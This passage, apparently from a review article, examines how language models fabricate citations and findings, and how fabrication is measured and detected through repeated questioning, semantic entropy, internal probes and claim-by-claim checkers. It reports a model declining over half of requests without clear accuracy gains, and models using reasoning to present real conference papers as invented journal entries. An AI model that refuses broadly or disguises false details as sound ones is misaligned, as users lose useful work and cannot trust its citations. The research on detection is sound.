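| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.2% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% | – |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 12.0% | 55.4% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every field that the team checked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 54.6%. The overall averages are a poor guide to the models that people use, because the 26 models include several very small ones and some that were three years old. Of the responses from the five models released in 2026, 35.3% were fabricated and 31.8% were fully correct.

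The authors were the weak point. In verifiable references, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically, the model named the right first author and made up the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers almost equally often, yet Sonnet got the authors right in 29% of them and Opus in 79%. A researcher who only checks that the title exists will miss this difference completely. (The scoring accepts "et al.", so a model that stops after the first author avoids the error.)

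Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, mainly because it declined more than half of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. Compared with Opus 4.6, it gave 8.3 fewer fabricated references per 100 requests, but also 42.8 fewer verifiable ones. It is therefore an improvement only if a fabricated reference does more than about five times as much harm as a verifiable one does good.

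There is also little evidence that Opus 4.8 declined mainly where it would have been wrong. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, slightly more often than Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the number of requests varied between models and some models did not cover all the passages.

A more serious problem is that in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated. They had found these fabrications in their earlier audit and wanted to see whether the same context would produce another. But a sentence that carried a false reference may make a claim that no paper supports, in which case the model has no correct reference to give and should decline. The other 19 passages had carried real references and served as controls. Comparing the two groups would show how much this matters, but the team doesn't report their rates separately.

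The published figures allow a rough check if we assume that every passage received the same number of responses. The 50 passages without a true source then account for 72.5% of all responses. Nine of the 26 models fabricated references more often than that, so they must also have fabricated some for control passages. Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of its responses, and the controls can account for at most 27.5 of those percentage points. It must therefore have named a real paper in at least 69% of its responses to the other 50 passages. So models did not have to invent a reference when a passage had no true source. Topaz and colleagues did not assess whether those real papers supported the sentences.

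The titles the models produced bore little resemblance to those of the removed references, with an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the models were not simply repeating false references already in print, either.

### Asking for lists of papers

Xu and colleagues gave models much more freedom. Each prompt named a field of computer science and an example paper, and asked for a fixed number of related references. The software could read 331,809 of the references that came back, and 50.3% of them had no matching title. DeepSeek did best, at 14.2%, followed by GLM-4.5 and Claude 4, at 21% and 22%. GPT-5 fabricated 51%, Grok 4 80% and Tencent's Hunyuan 95%. (Half of the requests had a search option switched on, which made no consistent difference.)

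The field mattered almost as much as the model. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in "Other Computer Science". Some of these figures have little to do with knowledge of a field, though. Grok 4 had a rate of 100% for artificial intelligence, but the team found that most of its output was stitched together from pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

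References with recent dates were also far less reliable. The rate rose from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. These are the dates the models wrote, which are not always the dates of real papers. If a model's training text contains few or no papers from 2025, a reference it dates to that year is almost certain to be false.

Naser approached the same question by asking models for the most important and influential papers on a topic in one prompt ("seminal") and the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025 in another ("recent"). The rates were 55.0% for the seminal prompt and 74.1% for the recent one, and all ten models did worse on recent work.

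This effect is in the same direction as the one Xu and colleagues found, but Naser's overall rate, 41.7%, is lower than both of the separate rates. An average of the two can't be lower than both, so the overall figure must include other references.

The prompts in Naser's appendix suggest where they came from. In a further condition, the models had to pick the best five papers from a supplied list. They only had to copy these references, so nearly all should be real. Naser does not report this condition separately, but the design allows an estimate of its size. Each model answered 1,212 requests for references. Of these, 606 relied on memory (101 topics, two kinds of request and three repetitions), which leaves 606 that supplied a list. Including so many copied references would pull the overall fabrication rate well below the rates for recent and seminal requests. Alternatively, the comparison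 of recent and seminal requests may have counted each distinct title once, which would raise both rates because real papers recur more often than false ones.

If the lists are the explanation, Naser's ranking of models, which runs from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, may be misleading. A model that picked five papers from every list would have produced 3,030 references from the lists alone. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 in total, and GPT-5-nano about as few, while the eight models from other developers and generations produced between 6,800 and 9,000 each. Most of GPT-5-mini's references therefore probably came from the lists, so 11.4% is a poor guide to its memory. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these models to cite only when confident. That could well explain why they gave so few references from memory, but it doesn't make the percentages comparable.

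Naser advises trusting references that several models give independently, but the lists may also make this method look more reliable than it is. The software confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. It also confirmed 88.9% of references that a model repeated in at least two of three runs, against 28.6% of those that appeared once. But models that choose from the same list will agree on real papers whether or not they remember them.

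Xu and colleagues, whose models had no such lists, provide better evidence that models repeat real references more often than false ones. On a scale where 0 means a model never repeats a title and values near 1 mean it nearly always does, DeepSeek scored 0.58 for its real references and 0.23 for its false ones. This supports the advice to ask the same question several times, though the benefit may be smaller than Naser's figures imply.

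Naser also trained a program to recognise false references by their appearance alone. It classified 79% of references correctly, compared with 58% for calling every reference real. False references tended to have fewer authors and rarely included "et al.". Because the "probable" references were labelled false in the training data, the program partly learned to recognise real papers with imperfect details.

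### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Differences between fields are hard to interpret because fields differ in many ways at once. Linardon and colleagues stayed within psychiatry and compared major depressive disorder, which is widely known and heavily studied, with binge eating disorder, which is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each disorder, one general and one on digital treatments. They requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 references per review. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references in the six reviews.

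| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o fabricated far fewer references for depression than for the other two disorders. The narrower topic raised the fabrication rate sharply for binge eating disorder but lowered it for body dysmorphic disorder. Each cell of the table comes from a single review, and a second attempt at the same prompt might have turned out quite differently. The study's statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent even though they come from only six reviews, so the tests overstate how certain the differences are.

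Only 77 of the 141 real references had no errors, so 44% of all the references were usable as they stood. The most common errors were in the identifiers. Most of the fabricated references also had a DOI, and 21 of those 33 DOIs opened an unrelated article.

Three disorders and one model are weak evidence by themselves, but the larger studies found a similar pattern. In Naser's experiment, the rate was lowest for language processing and artificial intelligence (26.6%), a field whose papers are mostly free online, and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), which publishes mainly in subscription journals. The rates for biomedicine and climate science were about 40%.

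### One model, three rates

DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in two of the large studies, and Xu and colleagues tested a model that their results call simply "DeepSeek", which may be the same version or a close relative. Its fabrication rate varies threefold:

| Study | Task | What counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | one missing reference in a biomedical passage | no matching title | 43.9% |
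| Naser | at least eight papers on a topic, or five from a list | fewer than 80 points | 28.9% |
| Naser | the same | fewer than 65 points | 14.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 to 30 papers in a field of computer science | title similarity of 0.90 or lower | 14.2% |

The main reason is probably how much choice the model has. A model that may name any 10 papers in computer vision can stick to famous ones. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the most frequent real reference in that field was the paper on U-Net, a widely used method for analysing medical images. A model that has to supply a reference for a particular sentence about adipose tissue needs a paper on that exact subject, and it may know none. Scientists who ask a specialised question are closer to this second case, so the rate from Topaz and colleagues is the better guide for them, despite the problem with the 50 passages.

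Like the fabrication rates, the ranking of models varies between studies. Five models appear in both Naser's study and that of Topaz and colleagues. Of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate when filling gaps (32.7%) and the highest when listing papers, whichever cut-off Naser used. Its low gap-filling rate may be partly because it declined 14.9% of those requests, but it still had the lowest rate of the five when its refusals are excluded.

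GPT-4o's error rates also depend on the task and the definitions used. It fabricated 20% of its references in the psychiatric reviews and 36% in the biomedical passages. Among its real references, Linardon and colleagues found wrong author lists in 15%, and Topaz and colleagues found them in 70%. Linardon's team counted a reference as real only if the authors roughly matched, so the 15% excludes the worst author errors.

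### How much the request contributes

Nearly all of these prompts demand complete references, and some make it hard to refuse honestly. Xu and colleagues told the models to provide exactly the requested number, with no explanations, no apologies and no empty lists. A model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers when asked for thirty would have to invent the rest or break the rules. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. Because such prompts press models to produce references, the resulting rates may well overstate fabrication in ordinary use.

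When vaguer sources are acceptable, models often use them. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of advice about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, classified every source that five AI tools gave. Of 40 sources from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 were general mentions of a guideline without publication details, and none were fabricated. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, which required full details, the same model fabricated 50.6% of its references. The two tasks differ in other ways too. A vague mention of a guideline is hard to check, but it doesn't send readers looking for a paper that doesn't exist.

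The ten models Naser tested gave no references in 3,030 responses to prompts that told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. Naser concluded that requests for references cause all the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models can follow an instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

Naboulsi ran a fairer comparison, giving twelve versions of open models the same questions under different instructions. With no added instruction, the finished and partly finished assistants fabricated a reference in an estimated 34% of responses. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the rate rose to 74%. A third prompt, which asked for a long, thorough answer without mentioning sources, led to much less fabrication than the request for citations, so length alone does not explain the increase.

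Naboulsi counts a response as fabricated if any of its references is false or doesn't support the claim. Responses to the request for citations contained more references, so more of them could be counted as fabricated even if the model was no less reliable. For example, if each reference had a 40% chance of being false, a response with one reference would fail 40% of the time and a response with two would fail 64% of the time. The questions were also about research papers and court cases, so they may have invited references without further prompting. Even so, 34% is far higher than Naser's zero.

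An instruction in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation had the opposite effect, reducing the share of responses with any reference from 68% to 32%, averaged over all twelve versions.

### Models released since July 2026

The newest model in these experiments on research papers is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Progress up to then was uneven. Topaz and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fabricated 35.9% of its responses, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fabricated 36.4%. GPT-5.5, released four months later, fabricated 14.5%. When the experiments included models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always found the fewest real papers.

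Evidence on later models comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law that includes a test in which models cite sections of statutes from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. Weaker models still did badly. The 33 models together produced 19,815 false citations, of which 16,209 named a law that does not exist. Two small Nemotron models from Nvidia produced most of these.

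These rates are far below those in the experiments on papers, and they suggest that the best recent models rarely invent a source in a body of text they know well. But a model can't guess the title of a research paper the way it can guess a section of a statute. Sections are numbered in order, so a model that names a well-known law and picks a plausible number will usually cite a section that exists, even if it is the wrong one.

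## Evidence on what models remember and whether they know it

A model can't work out a paper's title from a numbering system, so it has to remember the title from training. To test how well GPT-4.1 does this, Niimi asked it for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 references on Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 were fabricated.

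### Famous papers and obscure ones

Outsiders can't search GPT-4.1's training text, so Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details occur there. For the real papers, a program scored how closely each generated reference resembled the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores rose with the logarithm of the citation count:

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

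This line predicts a score of 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. It accounts for 56% of the variation in scores between papers. The scale is lenient, since a reference with invented co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers still scored 0.80.

Niimi also split the 100 references at the median of 818 citations and graded each from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (fully correct). The average grade was 1.245 in the upper half and 0.725 in the lower half. This comparison is partly circular, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so the fabricated references presumably all fell in the lower half. Leaving them out raises the lower average to about 1.09 and shrinks the gap by two thirds. The similarity scores are better evidence because they cover only real papers.

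Niimi reports that GPT-4.1 starts to recall references rather than invent them once a paper has about 90 citations, and reproduces them almost word for word beyond about 1,200. The evidence for both thresholds is weak. The lower one is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores, and every such curve has a midpoint, whether or not the model behaves differently there. The upper one is the citation count of the least cited paper whose reference came out nearly perfect. References to papers with far more citations still came out wrong. For a survey with 2,613 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title but got every author wrong. By the published averages, only about a quarter of the references in the upper half were fully correct.

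The theory of once-seen facts concerns details that a model has had almost no chance to learn, but Niimi's results suggest that models often fail to memorize the details of a reference even when the paper has been cited hundreds of times.

### Which details survive

Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more reliable at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals stayed mostly wrong until about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable at every citation count. Niimi attributes this to web pages and discussions often mentioning a title and first author, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists.

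The year showed no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a topic was active and picks a year from that period. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template in which the year was 2023. Niimi prints four examples of errors about well-known papers, and in all four GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022. When Topaz and colleagues instead asked for one particular missing paper, the year was nearly always right.

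A larger study also found that models were not especially prone to getting years wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine open models on 50 computer-science topics. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B, the best of these models, for 15 references at a time, it got 40% of titles, 41% of years and 13% of author lists right. The low figure for authors fits Niimi's result if the models usually got the first author right and invented the others, as Topaz and colleagues observed. Citation style did not affect accuracy, but list length did. Accuracy was highest for the first two references and fell sharply after that, so a short list is safer than a long one.

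### Interference between similar papers

Fame can also cause errors. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, both very highly cited. GPT-4.1 produced a reference titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with the 2020 paper's journal and seven of its eight authors. It gave the year as 2023 and the volume as 66, which fits the false year but not the real article (volume 63). Niimi counts this reference as partly correct, though it is fabricated by the title test.

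Niimi calls this *memory interference* and compares it to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. Recall in such a network settles on the nearest stored pattern, but two similar patterns can merge, and recall then produces a blend of them. Niimi presents this as an analogy, without evidence that GPT-4.1 works this way. If it is roughly right, more citations won't prevent this kind of error, because both papers were already famous.

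These results come from one model, one field and 100 references. Citation counts also only approximate how often a paper appears in the training data. Niimi collected them in October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and some papers will have gained many citations in between. The general link between frequency and recall has firmer support. Kandpal and colleagues, whom Niimi cites, found that models answer factual questions more accurately when the training data contains more documents relevant to the question. Niimi's exact thresholds, however, are not a sound basis for deciding whether to trust a reference.

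### Asking again

Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave blank any field it was unsure about, yet 85 of the 100 references contained an error. The model may have had no signal that distinguished remembered details from invented ones, or it may have had one and given the invented details anyway. Here, a model "knows" the difference if some measurable signal differs between its true and false output.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for such a signal in the answers to repeated questions. They had each of six models produce 1,000 titles, then tested two checks that use only the same model:

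- **Direct questions.** Ask ten times whether the paper exists. The score is the share of answers that say yes.
- **Indirect questions.** Ask three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the paper. Then have the model estimate how much the lists of authors overlap. The score is the average overlap.

The second check is modeled on how detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. In one example, a model said that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one session and Rao and Yehudayoff in another.

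Agrawal and colleagues measured each check by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. For GPT-4, the best direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect questions reached 0.878. Combining the two did better than either alone. Neither kind of question worked well on the smallest models.

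The checks fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues describe their methods as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

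*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) contains similar evidence for a newer model than GPT-4. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, without search, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Their published figures imply that about 89% of the low-effort references that reappeared in the high-effort list could be verified, compared with about 72% of those that didn't. Repetition is therefore some evidence that a reference is real, but a researcher who discarded every unrepeated reference would lose mostly real papers.

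### Semantic entropy

Comparing author lists works only for references. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a more general version, which could also apply to findings. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
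3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting hallucinations, gives the calculation. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into group *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*H* is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. With ten answers, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning.

Suppose the botanist from the constructed example asks each question ten times:

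| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | *H* |
|---|---|---|
| When do evening primrose flowers open? | dusk (9), dawn (1) | 0.33 |
| How does street lighting change nectar sugar? | 18% less (4), 30% less (3), no change (2), more sugar (1) | 1.28 |
| The same, from a model with a fixed false belief | 18% less (10) | 0 |

Grouping by meaning matters because "at dusk" and "as the sun goes down" are the same answer. If the program compared exact words and all ten replies were worded differently, the first two questions would both score 2.30.

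In the second row, the high value correctly shows the botanist that the 18% is unreliable. In the third row, the method fails for the same reason as the check that returned Hillier and Lieberman three times. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects *confabulations*, which are false answers that are also arbitrary. Within that limit, it works well. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for doctors, reports that the method found errors more reliably than measures based on token probabilities. Accuracy also rose when models answered only the questions with low entropy.

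Measuring semantic entropy takes a lot of computation, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out, because each question needs several answers, which must then be compared. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that takes less computation because it estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity as the model produces a single answer. This suggests that some trace of the uncertainty is present inside the model.

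### Signals inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They broke its internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how these affect each other. The earlier example of a mechanism that makes Claude decline to answer by default comes from this work, which also shows why that mechanism can fail.

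When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names make the group more active. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

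When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified". These experiments show that the features influence whether the model answers, which a correlation alone could not show.

The same features help explain a false reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study of these features. For Karpathy, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. The mechanism responded to Karpathy's familiar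 name, although the question was about his papers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had already found internal signals for known and unknown entities in other models. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. The researchers identified the signals in a base model and found that they also affected refusals in the finished assistant. They inferred that later training reuses a mechanism from pretraining.

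This evidence comes from a few chosen cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal range, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A familiarity signal would help least with references in the middle of Niimi's range. For these, the model often gets the title and first author right, so the signal should mark the paper as familiar even though the model still has to invent the co-authors and page numbers.

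### A separate signal for each detail

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by training *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a piece of its output is wrong. They fed Qwen2.5-32B's references back into the model and trained one probe each for titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs. Each probe detected errors in its own field well, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. When a probe was applied to a different field, such as a title probe to author lists, it did little better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59.

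These AUCs may overstate how much the model knows. The probes already did well in the model's second layer, where the activity still closely reflects the words themselves. A probe there could learn, for example, that references with recent dates are usually wrong, without detecting any uncertainty. Naser's program had some success at recognising false references from their text alone.

Chen and colleagues also identified small sets of neurons associated with errors in each field and switched them off. Title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8% and author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to about six references. Switching off the corresponding neurons lowered accuracy slightly for years and more for venues, and barely changed it for DOIs. The experiment therefore weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the method reduces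 errors across fields.

A probe trained on one kind of falsehood can also fail on another. Naboulsi cites Wen and colleagues, whose probe for intentionally misleading answers did not work on unintentionally misleading ones. Naboulsi therefore decided in advance that a near-chance probe result would show only that a probe trained for one task doesn't work on another, not that the model has no signal. A general "lie detector" for language models may miss false references for the same reason, and developers may have to build a detector specifically for them.

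### Doubts in written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show when a reference is unreliable. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, raising the reasoning effort increased the share of references that Mobini and colleagues could verify from 78.3% to 84.8%. The summaries of the model's reasoning also expressed caution and mentioned checking more often.

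However, within each effort setting, lists with more cautious summaries were no more accurate than the others. Harder topics may produce both more caution and more errors, which could hide a real benefit. A summary also covers all 20 references at once, so it can't show which are doubtful. A summary saying that the model considered whether its references exist isn't good evidence that they do.

Reasoning can turn a correct memory into a false reference. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for journal articles on 25 topics whose main papers appeared at conferences. The prompt required every field and gave no option to answer "I don't know". With reasoning off or at a minimum, most of the references were to real conference papers or preprints, which broke the journal-only rule. With reasoning on, the models broke the rule much less often,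 but they also presented more conference papers as journal articles. For example, a model gave the correct title, authors and year for the paper on Autoformer, a forecasting method presented at the NeurIPS conference, but placed it in an IEEE journal with an invented volume and page range.

| Share of references | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
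|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| Real, but disguised as a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Fabricated | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Remainder, apparently real journal articles | 12% | 65% | 21% | 49% |

With reasoning, the models mostly switched to real journal articles, as shown in the last row, which is calculated here from the other three. Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortions that are harder to detect, but that happened only in some cases. Niimi also infers from Autoformer's fame that the model remembered the correct venue, without testing it.

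### If the signal exists, and if it is weak

If a model has a usable signal and answers anyway, missing knowledge is only part of the problem. Agrawal and colleagues argued on these grounds that developers might reduce false references by changing how models generate text, without necessarily retraining them. A company could run the check before showing the answer, or reward the model for abstaining when the signal is low. None of this would mean the model is lying, since a probe can extract information the model never uses. Naboulsi explicitly does not claim deception.

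How much a check helps depends on how well it separates real references from false ones. If 20 of 100 references are false, a check with an AUC of 0.88, about what Agrawal and colleagues achieved with GPT-4, can typically remove 80% of the false references while keeping 80% of the real ones. That leaves 64 real references and 4 false ones, so the share of false references drops from 20% to 6%. With an AUC of 0.6, the check can remove about 57% of the false references while keeping about 57% of the real ones. That leaves 46 real references and 9 false ones, so 16% of the list is still false, and 34 of the 80 real references are lost.

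A model that uses a weak signal to decide when to abstain therefore becomes less useful without becoming much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 may be an example, since it declined more than half of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, but there was little sign that it declined mainly when it would have been wrong.

Even a strong signal of uncertainty leaves the consistent errors in place. For those, someone has to consult a source outside the model.

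## Tests for invented findings

Anyone who doubts a reference can look it up in Crossref or PubMed, but no index lists findings. If a search for the 18% drop in nectar sugar from the constructed example turns up nothing, someone still has to judge whether the search was thorough enough to be evidence that the finding was invented.

An unsourced number may also be right. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked each of five models 100 questions about orthodontics, without search. Their software flagged 53 of the 500 responses for giving several numbers with few or no verifiable citations. The researchers, both orthodontists, then rated the numbers without knowing which model had produced them. They found a wrong number in 9 of these responses and acceptable but unsourced numbers in 36, and could not decide about the other 8.

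Allaf and Ozcan accepted any value within the range that current evidence supports, so a number they accepted could still be invented. For example, if published studies put the loss of nectar sugar between 10% and 25%, they would accept 18% even if no study had reported it. So the nine responses contain errors, but nobody knows how many of the 36 contain invented findings.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

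Most tests of long answers check one claim at a time. FActScore did this for biographies in 2023, and LongFact extended the method to other subjects in 2024 with a checking program called SAFE. The procedure has three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one thing and make sense on their own.
2. Search for evidence on each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

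SAFE runs five Google searches per claim, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues point out in *HalluHard* (2026) that it reads only the snippets on the results page. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also lead it to mark a false claim as supported.

*FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual scores. If *S* of an answer's *n* claims have support, then

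precision = *S*/*n*  and  recall = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

where *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full marks. Without recall, an answer that made one safe claim and stopped would get a perfect score.

Suppose the botanist receives this shorter answer, again a constructed one:

> (a) Evening primrose flowers open around dusk. (b) Plants within ten metres of a street lamp produce nectar with 18% less sugar. (c) Artificial light can affect plants and their pollinators in several ways.

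The checker finds support for (a) and nothing on (b). It also finds support for (c), which is so vague that almost any paper on the subject will do. The score now depends on the rules:

| Rule | Claims counted | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts | a, b, c | 2 of 3 supported | 67% |
| Vague claims don't count | a, b | 1 of 2 supported | 50% |
| Only contradicted claims are errors | a, b, c | 0 of 3 contradicted | 100% |

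Dropping vague claims can also raise a score. If the checker had found no support for (c), the answer would have scored 33% with (c) and 50% without it.

Published tools differ in which claims they check and how they treat claims missing from the reference answer. SAFE discards claims it considers irrelevant, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites criticism that this removes many claims that a checker could have verified. A later tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades answers against a reference answer. Under these instructions, the model should excuse vague errors and should not treat a claim as a hallucination just because the reference answer lacks it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) is stricter. It measures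 how far a reference conclusion supports each generated claim, so a true finding that the reference omits can lower the score.

The lenient rule is less likely to count a true but unsourced finding as invented. But it is also likely to miss invented findings, because a made-up result, such as the 18% loss of nectar sugar, seldom contradicts anything in print.

### Research questions in HalluHard

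HalluHard is a benchmark for checking individual claims in models' answers to questions about research, law, medicine and programming. For the research questions, GPT-5-mini wrote 250 from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations and half had more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues used 100 of these questions, and a second model added two follow-up questions to each. Every prompt included an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

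The checking program took up to five claims from each answer. For each claim, it searched the web up to five times, opened pages and PDFs, and picked out about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then assessed whether the cited source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

Without search, the rates for research questions ranged from 75.3% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 96.9% for GPT-5-nano. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 84.0%. For GPT-5.2, 28.1% of claims had a faulty reference, and in another 47% the reference was correct but did not support the claim.

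The share of invented findings is probably much lower than these figures. Fan and colleagues print their instructions for legal questions, which they describe as similar to those for research. Under these instructions, a reference fails if one detail is wrong or if it only partly supports the claim. Their example of a hallucination is a false detail about a real paper, not an invented finding. The example is a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its creators wanted answers that would not change over time.

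The checker is reasonably accurate. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, and the checker's decisions matched their joint verdict on 87.9%.

A more serious limitation is that the program extracts only claims with citations, so it would never check the botanist's 18%, which has none. HalluHard therefore measures falsely sourced findings, and a model that left its doubtful claims uncited would seem more reliable than it was.

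### What happens when prompts demand citations

Models may shift between giving faulty references and making unsupported claims. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, collected 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They varied how strictly the prompt demanded citations and checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter demands were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such demands more often led to unsupported conceptual claims.

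Thirty-six documents are very few for establishing a trade-off. If the four systems wrote equal numbers, each wrote nine. If, for example, unsupported claims appeared in 6 of 18 documents from strict prompts and 12 of 18 from free ones, the doubling could still be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give *p* = 0.09. Counting individual references or claims would produce a larger sample, but those from the same document are not independent.

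The result for references is still believable, because Naboulsi's larger experiment also found more fabrication when prompts asked for citations, and Naser's models gave no references when told not to. There is much less evidence for the result for claims. It may also be partly due to how errors were categorized, since a claim with a false reference counts as a reference error, while the same claim without the reference can only count as unsupported. A model might invent equally many findings whether or not the prompt demands citations. To find out, someone would have to check the findings themselves under both kinds of prompt.

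### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can test a model for invented findings without searching for evidence if they ask it about something that doesn't exist, since any specific detail in the answer must be false. *HalluLens* (2025) did this with invented animals, plants and medicines, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica".

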